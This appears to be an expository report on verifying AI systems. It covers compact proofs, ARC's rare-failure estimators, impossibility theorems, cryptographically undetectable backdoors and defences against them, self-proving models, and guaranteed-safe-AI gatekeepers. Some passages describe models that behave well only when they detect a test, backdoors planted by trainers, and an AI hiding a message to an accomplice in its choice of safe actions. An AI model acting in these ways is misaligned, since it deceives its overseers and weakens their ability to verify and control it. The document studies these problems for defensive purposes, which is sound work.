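Any explanation of a trained network leaves something out. In an experiment, researchers can delete the unexplained part and see whether the model still works. When Gross and colleagues deleted the effect of word order on attention, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. To prove something about the real model, however, researchers have to keep the unexplained part and assume it takes whatever values do the most damage.

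The difference matters most when errors accumulate. If 1,000 errors are each either +0.01 or −0.01, the worst case is that they all have the same sign and add up to 10 in size. If the signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 0.3. Depth widens the gap. If each layer could at worst double an error, 20 layers could multiply it by about a million, even if errors hardly grow in practice.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a model with a single layer. The table that determines attention is the product of several smaller tables. Its strongest pattern, which depends on the size of the numbers, is about 620 times as strong as the next. To save work, they simplified each smaller table before multiplying them. The proof then had to assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst way, so its upper limit on the error was orders of magnitude above the real error, and the accuracy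 it guaranteed was trivial.

They call such leftovers structureless noise and suspect that, in many networks, there is no short, readable reason why the noise doesn't build up. If they are right, better interpretability will not be enough to make worst-case proofs short.

Later work has extended to larger models, but it has not produced a useful bound for any of them as a whole. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a follow-up on networks trained to perform group operations, such as addition on a clock face, in which a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. But researchers had to write every proof by hand, for each model and each task.

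The 2026 paper outlines a way to automate this step with a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activity of many layers at once as a combination of features from one shared list. A general procedure then uses the crosscoder to derive an upper limit on the model's error. The error after each layer is at most the incoming error times the largest factor by which the layer can amplify a difference between inputs, plus the crosscoder's own error at that layer.

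The main experiments used a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The bound was informative for a single layer of the kind that follows attention, but it guaranteed nothing for the whole model. Part of the error arises because several features act on the same unit at once. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's share of a unit's input from 30% to 80%, but made the crosscoder's description of the model about 20% less accurate. There was still no informative bound for the whole model.

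*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses proof to support the explanation. Researchers often explain a behaviour by pointing to a circuit, a subset of the network's components that seems to produce it, and they usually test the explanation on a sample of inputs. The paper uses neural network verifiers to find circuits that provably agree with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside that region, and the reported experiments are on vision models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) says that there is still no general logic for deriving formal claims from interpretability results.

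### An estimate that can be revised

Gross and colleagues suggested that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with typical-case ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded them, has made this its main line of research. ARC has described its aim as combining mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, but its approach gives up the certainty of a proof.

ARC's substitute for proof is the heuristic argument, which derives an estimate from the structure of a computation. The default assumption is that two quantities are unrelated until someone points out a reason they would be related. For the 1,000 small errors, a heuristic argument would give a typical total of 0.3. If someone then showed that the errors had a common cause, the estimate would go up, whereas a valid proof never needs such a correction.

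The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows how understanding a model's internals could help estimate the probability of a failure too rare to observe. Suppose a detector classes an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If researchers understand the model well enough to see that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. They would need about three million runs to measure the conditions separately, but about 10¹⁸ to observe the failure directly. Even a billion runs without a failure would show only that the rate is below three in a billion, by the rule of three.

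The estimate depends on the assumption that the conditions are independent. If two of them depended on the same internal signal and always occurred together, the probability would be 10⁻¹², a million times higher, and the original calculation would not reveal this.

ARC also wants its estimators to be "mechanistic", a term it has not formally defined. The rough rule is never to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose that the known structure of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 random inputs. An ordinary statistician would conclude that it nearly always returns 1. A mechanistic estimator changes its estimate for those 100 inputs but keeps it at 0 for all the others until given a structural reason to change it. ARC is worried about models that behave well only when they detect a test. Good results on sampled inputs are misleading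 for such models, though the rule looks perverse for an ordinary network.

ARC conjectures that for every network design there is a mechanistic estimator that, given a suitable explanation of the particular network, is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same computing time. It calls this the "matching sampling principle". ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit.

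### Experiments on rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned the problem into a test with known answers. They took three language models, with one, two and four layers, and asked how likely a random input was to make each model choose a particular next token. Each model had tens of millions of weights, most of them in the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. The inputs came from eight simple distributions, such as random strings of hexadecimal characters or of Python code.

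They ran each model about 4.3 billion times per recipe to find the true probabilities, and kept tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs, so direct sampling would almost always have found no occurrences of a given token.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling, which samples a rare event more often than it occurs and then corrects for the difference. Suppose a model fails exactly when the input contains a certain word, and one input in a million contains it. A researcher can draw inputs so that half of them contain the word. Half of the runs then fail, but each failure gets a weight of two in a million, because the word is 500,000 times as common in the sample as in ordinary inputs. The weighted average over all runs is one in a million, the true failure rate.

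Importance sampling works only if the researcher can find inputs that cause the failure, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function with a 256-bit output. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but anyone who knows what the model computes can treat its output as random and estimate the probability of the chosen output as 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

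The other two methods don't need an input that makes the model fail. The better of them, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the activity just before the model's output into two parts, assumes they are independent, and pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The importance sampling methods performed better still, and all three beat direct sampling.

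Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, question that ranking. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, because many methods often returned exactly zero, which the original scoring formula couldn't handle. This adjustment wouldn't be possible for a real failure, because nobody would know the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu devised a score that handles zeros without it. On the same models, they found that importance sampling often failed on the rarest tokens because it never found an input that produced them.

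They also tested a new method that approaches a rare event in stages. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, can be broken into nine successive steps, with one in ten cases passing each step. The method estimates each of these larger probabilities and multiplies them. It beat the older method, quadratic logit decomposition, on all three models when the score treated overestimates and underestimates alike. The older method did better on scores that penalise underestimates heavily, because its errors tend to be overestimates. An auditor would probably prefer the older method, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed catastrophe.

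All these experiments concern one token at a time, and a developer could simply block a dangerous token. Parulekar and Liu point to Angell and colleagues (2026), whose method covers whole replies. For a fixed prompt, the method pushes a model's internal activity towards harmful answers and then corrects for the push, as importance sampling does. It still has to produce harmful replies to count them.

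ARC's strongest published result is an algorithm that estimates a network's average output without running the network on any input. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies it to plain layered networks with random, untrained weights and normally distributed inputs. The algorithm starts from the mean and variance of the inputs and calculates the corresponding statistics for each layer in turn. More detailed versions also track how far each layer's activity departs from a normal distribution.

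For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, or about 330,000 weights, the best versions were 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. In a test on rare events, the algorithm was given enough compute for 5,695 ordinary runs. Its typical error stayed under 30% for probabilities of around one in 570,000. At such low probabilities, an estimate from 5,695 samples is less accurate than a guess of zero.

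These random networks are untrained, which makes them a favourable case for a method that presumes independence. Wu and colleagues say that their guarantees do not extend to trained networks, which they name as a key challenge. In a personal account, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure in a network and feed it to an estimator. He adds that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC has launched a public contest to improve the algorithms for random networks.

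### Whom the outsider has to trust

An outsider who has the weights can check a compact proof without trusting anyone at the developer. The outsider has to check the general argument only once for each network design, and can then run the program on the weights to get the guaranteed accuracy. A developer would gain nothing by supplying a false explanation, because the guaranteed accuracy would come out low.

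A heuristic estimate gives no such protection, because the explanation goes into the calculation and a false one can make a dangerous model look safe. *Competing with sampling* says that the estimator need not be able to verify the explanation. Its example is a training procedure that tries many sets of weights and keeps one that is unusually bad by chance. The explanation can include this fact but not a short proof of it, so the estimator has to use it without verification. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers a version with verifiable explanations, but it would multiply the computing time by a factor proportional to the size of the network, which ARC does not expect to be feasible.

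ARC proposes producing the explanation during training, by recording structure as it forms. Its researcher gives a cryptographic reason. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing in practice beyond its inputs and outputs. If a developer could scramble a network in the same way, analyzing the finished weights would not help. An auditor would have to watch the training or obtain a record of it that the developer could not have forged.

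The auditor could test an estimator on failures common enough to sample. Good results would be some evidence that its estimates of rarer failures are accurate too, but an unnoticed connection, like the shared signal in ARC's example, might matter only for the rarest failures. ARC also aims for accuracy on average over the randomness of training. That would not protect against a developer who deliberately picked weights on which the estimator fails, and Wu and colleagues list networks with adversarially chosen weights as an open problem.

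Neither approach has scaled close to the size of a frontier model. Compact proofs give useful bounds for whole networks with thousands of weights, while large language models have billions. Methods that estimate the probability of rare outputs work on language models with tens of millions of weights, but only for single tokens and artificial inputs.

### Readable explanations and usable ones

The explanation of the four-number models, that they attend to the largest number and copy it, is simple enough for people to read and remember. But proving a bound also requires knowing how much more attention a larger number gets, how accurately the head copies it, and how much error everything the explanation omits could cause. For much larger networks, ARC expects the useful explanations to be formal objects that may be as big as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person.

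Researchers can still use proofs to judge the explanations they do find. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures an explanation's quality by how compact a proof it allows, since a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. This partly answers the question in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) of how anyone can be confident in an explanation when several fit the same behaviour. Researchers can turn two rival explanations into proofs, and if the proofs are the same length, the explanation that gives the tighter bound has captured more of what the network does.

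An unreadable explanation does little harm in a proof, because a machine can check the proof. It is a serious drawback in a heuristic estimate, where an outsider has no proof to check and the obvious way to catch a false explanation is to read it.

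## Do impossibility theorems rule out verifying advanced AI?

Critics of formal verification cite several theorems showing that certain kinds of verification are impossible. The theorems are correct, but each rests on assumptions, and critics sometimes draw broader conclusions from them than those assumptions allow.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem (1953) concerns what programs do, not how their code is written. A property of behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives an agent staying within its refund limit as an example of such a property.

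The household's payment program shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a checker could read any program and always determine correctly whether it can spend more than 100 dollars. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on a copy of its own code, spends 1,000 dollars if the answer is "safe", and spends nothing otherwise. Either answer would be wrong, so the checker can't exist.

This trick does not defeat a checker that may also answer "unknown". Such a checker fails to certify a program that spends nothing, but it never certifies a dangerous one. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is always right, always finishes and gives a yes-or-no answer for every program. A regulator doesn't need such a checker, because it can ask the developer for a proof and reject any system that comes without one.

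The theorems also don't rule out proofs about particular programs. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it adds 1 to its input, but anyone can see that a program consisting of the line "return *n* + 1" does. In the forum debate on the limits of formal verification, Steve Omohundro, an advocate of provably safe AI, likewise argued that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design their systems to be verifiable.

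*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) applies the theorem to content moderation, code review and AI alignment, and concludes that guarantees in these areas "can never be total". That is true of a procedure meant to judge arbitrary programs, but the guarantee about the payment program is total because it covers every possible sequence of requests.

Critics also cite Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that can be neither proved nor refuted. A developer could therefore build a safe system whose safety nobody can prove from the chosen axioms. A regulator who insisted on proof would reject that system, depriving the public of a safe product but not letting a dangerous one through.

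### More prompts than anyone can try

Rice's theorem assumes programs with unlimited memory and inputs of any length. A language model with fixed weights and a maximum prompt length is a finite function, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. An auditor could in principle compute the possible replies to each prompt and check whether any reply breaks a given rule.

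Trying every prompt is hopeless in practice. A computer that had tried a trillion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have finished only about 4 × 10²⁹. A usable proof has to cover enormous numbers of prompts at once, and because verification is NP-complete even for simple networks, probably no method can do this quickly in every case.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that verifiably safe general AI is impossible, but concedes that exhaustive search can settle the safety of any one fixed, finite system. He is replying to Melo and colleagues (2025), who, on his account, proposed to escape undecidability by restricting AI to finite systems that always halt. This works only if the inputs are bounded too. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run some other program for *n* steps, and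 misbehave if that program has finished by then. It would always halt, but it would be safe only if the other program never finishes, which no algorithm can decide in general.

Rice's theorem applies to an agent that can write and run code and store unlimited notes, because such an agent can carry out any computation. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) works out how the theorem applies to agents that interact with their surroundings. Every real computer has finite memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. But the number of possible states of a terabyte of storage has about 2.4 trillion digits, which is far too many states to check one by one. The theorem is therefore the better guide to what an auditor can expect from a general-purpose checker.

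### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's main reply to the finite-system argument is that a general AI would not stay fixed. He cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in every finite structure. He treats these structures as possible hardware configurations. An auditor normally needs a guarantee only for the machine in use, but he argues that a system able to rewrite itself might take on any of the other configurations.

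He then proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether a safety property will still hold after the program next modifies itself. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "this program's safety status stays the same after the update". It assumes an update procedure that would turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

A system can be built to avoid that assumption. Suppose the payment program may replace its own shopping code, but installs a new version only with a certificate that total spending will stay within 100 dollars. The first version obeys the limit, and no update can break it, so by induction every later version obeys it. The versions may differ in every other way. This example contradicts Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. He treats such restrictions on updates as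 a loss of generality, and they do limit the system, which has to refuse improvements that nobody can prove safe.

The proof checker's rules would have to stay fixed. Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the checker couldn't certify a replacement that used stronger axioms.

Gumbau Mezquita adds that a second AI can't solve the problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI and need its own supervisor. This may be true of a supervisor that has to work out for itself whether the first AI is safe, but not of a proof checker, which can be a small program because it only checks a proof that somebody else has found. Nobody has a certificate of this sort for a frontier model, but that is because specifications are missing and proofs take a lot of work, not because of these theorems.

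### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A result from cryptography is more troubling for auditors, because it applies to finite networks. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key control a model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a key that it can use to alter a few unimportant digits of any application so that the model approves it, and it can sell this service to applicants.

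A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one. If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier, as long as the auditor can only run the model. The auditor could not feasibly find even one input on which the tampered model and the original differ.

For some simple kinds of network, including those with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, the backdoor stays undetectable even if the auditor has all the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure uses. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems, such as the problems about high-dimensional lattices that some modern encryption also relies on. No such proof exists for the transformers behind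 chatbots, so the theorem doesn't establish that a backdoor in a frontier model could be hidden this well. It does show that, for some kinds of network, inspecting the finished weights and finding nothing wrong isn't enough to rule out a backdoor.

The theorem also limits proofs of robustness. Suppose a training method always produced robust networks, and a dishonest trainer could backdoor them undetectably. Every input to a backdoored network would have a close neighbour that gets a different answer, so a sound verifier would never certify that network. If the verifier were also fast and certified the honest networks, it would distinguish them from backdoored ones, contradicting the assumption that the backdoor is undetectable. A fast, sound verifier would therefore certify almost none of the honest networks, even though they are robust.

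An auditor can avoid the problem by checking the training instead of the finished model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the auditor supply the random numbers used in training and that the trainer prove it ran the agreed procedure with them. They warn that this suits a company that only rents out computing power, but is much harder to apply when the trainer also contributes expertise, as AI developers do, because then there is no standard procedure to compare with. Further training by the customer may not remove a backdoor either, since backdoors based on digital signatures can survive it.

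An attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data has less power than a dishonest trainer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors installed only through the labels of training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender can learn to recognise it too by running the same training on a similar set, so the attacker cannot install a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. However, the defender needs as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, and an auditor who does not suspect a backdoor may have none.

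### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, aim to avoid ever running the model on the input that the attacker prepared. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see.

Suppose a model is meant to multiply a whole number by a fixed number, which the user doesn't know, and return the remainder after division by 1,009. An attacker has made it wrong on 15% of the inputs from 0 to 1,008, including the one the user cares about, *x*. The user picks a random number *r* in that range, asks the model about *x* + *r* and about *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first, using remainders throughout. Each question on its own is a random input, so each answer is wrong with probability 15%, and the difference is right at least 70% of the time. If the user repeats this many times with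 fresh values of *r*, the most common result is almost certainly correct, even though the user never learns which inputs the attacker corrupted.

The method requires no trust in the model, but it depends on knowing that the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. The paper gives methods for answers that are close to linear or polynomial functions, and for a class that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that good loan decisions, let alone good chatbot replies, follow such a pattern. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

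### Models that prove their answers

Another way to guard against a hidden backdoor is to check every answer, regardless of how the model produced it. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true, and the verifier may ask questions before deciding. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to prove to a verifier that its own answers are correct.

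The verifier is an ordinary program that people write for one task with a known definition of the right answer. It must satisfy two conditions:

- *Completeness*: for every input, an honest prover can always convince the verifier of the right answer.
- *Soundness*: for every input and every wrong answer, no prover can convince the verifier with probability greater than *s*, where *s* is a small number.

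A model's verifiability, β, is the probability that it gives an answer and convinces the verifier that the answer is correct, for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. The model's accuracy on the same distribution is at least β − *s*, where *s* is the soundness error, the maximum probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer. Soundness doesn't depend on the model, so it also holds for a backdoored one.

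The experiments use the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159 it is 53. The model proves this by supplying the multipliers 1 and −1, because 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide 53, so no common divisor can be larger. The verifier only has to check this equation and that 53 divides both numbers. It never accepts a wrong answer, so *s* is 0.

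Amit and colleagues trained a transformer with 6.3 million weights on numbers up to 10,000. In transcript learning, the model learns to imitate proofs that the verifier accepts. They also tried adding intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor, to the training examples. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own proofs, and the training procedure adjusts the weights only when the verifier accepts one.

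| Training method | Correct answers | Answers proved to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The run with verifier feedback took more than a month on one graphics processor, while runs with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes each. The models also proved answers that needed more steps than their training examples included, so they had not just learned to copy out the algorithm. But each new task needs its own verifier and, so far, its own trained model.

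### One answer or the average

The model in the last row answers about 986 of 1,000 typical questions correctly, but a user who knows only this average can't tell which 14 answers are wrong. Running the verifier separates the answers into about 960 that are certainly correct and 40 without a valid proof, about 26 of which are also correct.

The difference between accuracy and soundness is greater when an attacker chooses the input. An accuracy figure applies only to the distribution of inputs it was measured on, and even a backdoored loan model can be highly accurate on ordinary applications. Soundness applies to every input, so an attacker can at worst make the model fail to prove its answer.

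Interactive proofs can also establish a model's average performance. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes earlier work on "PAC verification", in which the prover shows that a learned model is probably approximately correct, meaning it very likely has a low error rate on a given distribution. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) develops proofs of statistical claims about a model. The model's owner can produce these proofs by running evaluations, without training the model to write them. A regulator could use such a proof to check a published accuracy figure, but the bank's backdoored model would pass this check.

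Guarantees about a single answer and guarantees about average accuracy both require a definition of a correct answer. Without one, a verifier can't reliably reject wrong answers, and nobody can measure how often the model is right. Mathematicians have such a definition for the greatest common divisor, but nobody has one for a harmless reply, so people have to judge whether a reply is harmless.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) treat human judgment as an oracle, a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect. The prover and the verifier can both consult it, but the verifier should consult it far less often than the full task would require. No interactive proof with a single prover can achieve this for every such task, because if the result depends on all of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check them all. One alternative is debate, in which two AI models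 argue opposite sides before a human judge, but it assumes that the models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful.

Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the task is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. In their most efficient protocol for such tasks, the verifier checks roughly 1/ε answers. They suggest making tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

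This helps less when a single bad passage can make a document dangerous. Suppose several people judge each of 1,000 passages. Reversing the majority on one passage changes only about one answer in 2,000, so ε must be smaller than 1/2,000. The verifier then needs at least 2,000 human judgments, twice as many as if one person judged every passage.

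## Can a system be proved safe without proving anything about the model inside it?

A verifier can confirm a greatest common divisor without any information about the model that found it. Dalrymple and colleagues want to check an AI system's actions in a similar way, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. An untrusted model may propose any action, but the action takes effect only after a verifier has shown that its consequences will be acceptable. The guarantee concerns only the model's outputs, so it doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model or whether anyone can interpret it.

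The consequences of a model's output depend on the world as well as on the model. For example, the proofs about the ACAS Xu collision-warning networks cover only the advice a network gives. Whether two aircraft collide also depends on how the pilots respond and how the aircraft move, so a proof about collisions requires a mathematical description of both.

### World model, specification and verifier

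The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns what may happen next. It can return a set of probability distributions instead of one, so a modeller who knows only that the chance of rain is between 10% and 30% can include every value in that range. The safety specification assigns a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt, to each pairing of a policy (the AI system's rule for choosing actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or bounds this value, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues say this range should ideally come from collective deliberation about acceptable risk.

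They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked as intended.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Verdicts of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
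| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logical formula that uses learned networks for some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | Parts written by AI, all audited by people | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
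| 6 | – | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want in every context | The same sampling, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | – | – | As level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | Sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

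Having no world model can be the highest level, as with the spending program, because its limit can be proved without describing the household or the shops. Few useful properties can be proved this way. Engineers can write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machine learning will often be needed to build models of human users, the economy or an ecosystem. One system can use models at different levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

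They think strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check the proof.

A world model may also be easier to understand than the AI system itself. The rules of chess fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well may be very hard to explain. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that in other domains, too, it may be easier to describe a powerful model's surroundings than to interpret its weights, but they leave this as an empirical question for each domain.

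### Bridges and aggressive drivers

They begin their case against relying on tests alone with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, they write, and a deeper theory of structures has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They want AI developers to likewise move from trial and error to calculation, and they want society to state how often it will tolerate harm of a given size.

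Conditions in real use can also drift away from those in the tests. A self-driving car may have an excellent record until other drivers get used to such cars and start driving aggressively around them. An AI system could change its surroundings much more than a car does, so Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should expect conditions to shift. They add that tests can't easily rule out that a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested.

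To write a world model, the developer must state what it assumes about other drivers, and a proof then covers every case the model allows. A proof based on the assumption that drivers are courteous would become as misleading as the test record once drivers became aggressive, but because the assumption is written down, an outsider can challenge it. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system while it runs to detect when an assumption no longer holds, and they still want developers to use tests as one of several layers of protection.

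### A gatekeeper for a water tank

A gatekeeper is a component that lets a proposal take effect only if it passes a check against the specification. Steve Omohundro, one of the framework's authors, says the AI system must supply a proof along with each solution. The gatekeeper then only has to check the proof.

Suppose an AI system controls the pump that drains a small storm-water tank. Marks on the wall run from 0, when the tank is empty, to 4, when it overflows. The water is at mark 1 when the system proposes a pump setting. According to the world model, the level then changes by one mark each minute. It rises with probability 1/11, when rain outpaces the pump, and otherwise falls. The job ends when the tank is empty or overflows. Under the specification, the chance of an overflow must be at most 0.1%.

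Along with the setting, the system submits a certificate, which here is a function *V* that assigns a number to each level:

| Level | 0 (empty) | 1 (start) | 2 | 3 | 4 (overflow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *V* | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

The gatekeeper confirms that *V* is never negative, starts at 0.001, and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. It also confirms that the expected value of *V* never rises. From mark 2, for example, *V* goes to 0.1 with probability 1/11 and to 0.001 with probability 10/11. The average is (0.1 + 0.01)/11 = 0.01, which is the value at mark 2. The same calculation works at marks 1 and 3.

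These facts prove the specification. The expected value of *V* starts at 0.001 and can't rise, so it stays at or below 0.001 however long the job lasts. If *p* is the probability of an overflow, the cases that end in an overflow contribute at least *p* × 1 to the expected value, and the other cases can't reduce it, because *V* is never negative. So *p* is at most 0.001, or 0.1%. Mathematicians call a process whose expected value never rises a supermartingale.

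If the AI system had proposed a weaker setting, under which the water rises with probability 2/11, the expected value of *V* from mark 2 would have gone up to 0.019, and the gatekeeper would have rejected the proposal. The certificate remains valid for any probability of a rise between 0 and 1/11, even if the probability changes every minute, so it doesn't require an exact forecast. A world model that allows this whole range is conservative, because it includes more possibilities than will occur.

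The 0.1% bound holds only within the world model. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5% chance that the model omits something that matters, such as a blocked drain. If the outsider assumes that the tank will overflow in that case, the bound they can rely on is 5% + 0.1% = 5.1%. A certificate a hundred times stronger would lower this only to 5.001%, while better evidence about the drains could lower it much further.

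A safety guarantee based on a world model weakens over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A specification proved for *n* steps then holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. One remedy they propose is to approve the AI system for a limited period, after which it has to pass verification again or hand over to a safe mode.

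### Certificates that a machine learns

*V* is easy to write down for a tank with five marks. A power grid has far too many variables for that, and there may be no neat formula that would serve as a proof. Ammann proposes neural certificates for such systems in *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis from May 2026. A neural certificate is a function like *V*, represented by a trained neural network. Training finds a candidate function, which is the difficult part, and a small trusted checker then confirms that it satisfies the conditions.

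For the tank, a network with four units is enough:

*V*(*L*) = 0.0001 + 0.0009 relu(*L*) + 0.0081 relu(*L* − 1) + 0.081 relu(*L* − 2) + 0.81 relu(*L* − 3)

Here *L* is the water level, and the formula gives exactly the values in the table. A first attempt at training might produce a network with only three units:

*V*(*L*) = 0.001 + 0.009 relu(*L* − 1) + 0.081 relu(*L* − 2) + 0.81 relu(*L* − 3)

This network agrees with the table at marks 1 to 4 but gives 0.001 for the empty tank as well. The expected value from mark 1 is then about 0.0018, higher than 0.001. The checker rejects the certificate and returns mark 1 as a counterexample, and training continues with that case added.

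A real system has continuous quantities, so the checker has to confirm the conditions for infinitely many states. This is a neural network verification problem, so it has the same size limits. The 2026 verification competition included small controllers combined with certificates of this kind.

The certificate can be much smaller than the AI system that produced it, but it has to account for whatever controls the pump. If the pump has a fixed setting, the verifier doesn't need to analyse the AI system. If a neural network adjusts the pump every minute, the next water level depends on that network's output, so the verifier has to analyse the network together with *V*. The verifier can therefore leave out the large model only if that model outputs something the verifier can analyse, such as a plan, an ordinary program or a small network.

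Some gatekeepers don't need a certificate from the AI system. In the black-box simplex architecture, the gatekeeper checks only that a simple backup controller could still keep the system safe after the next step or two. Suppose the tank has an emergency drain that can always empty it safely from mark 2 or below. At mark 1, the gatekeeper lets the AI system choose any pump setting, because the water can reach at most mark 2 within a minute. At mark 2, the gatekeeper opens the drain. The tank never overflows, whatever the AI system does, provided that the level can't move faster than one mark a minute and the drain works.

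Even a safe action can carry a hidden message. If 1,024 pump schedules would all pass the check, an AI system could use its choice among them to send 10 bits of information to an accomplice. Nora Ammann, who also helped write the framework, suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only one that meets the specification. The AI system can then either give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical tasks have only one acceptable solution, so she also mentions a weaker option, limiting how much information the choice can carry.

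### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. He gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that software faults would not make it fail, but nobody proved that it would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

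Dickson also argues that if it were practical to prove that a drone can't crash or that a DNA synthesiser can't make smallpox, someone would probably have done so already, because such proofs would have been valuable long before advanced AI.

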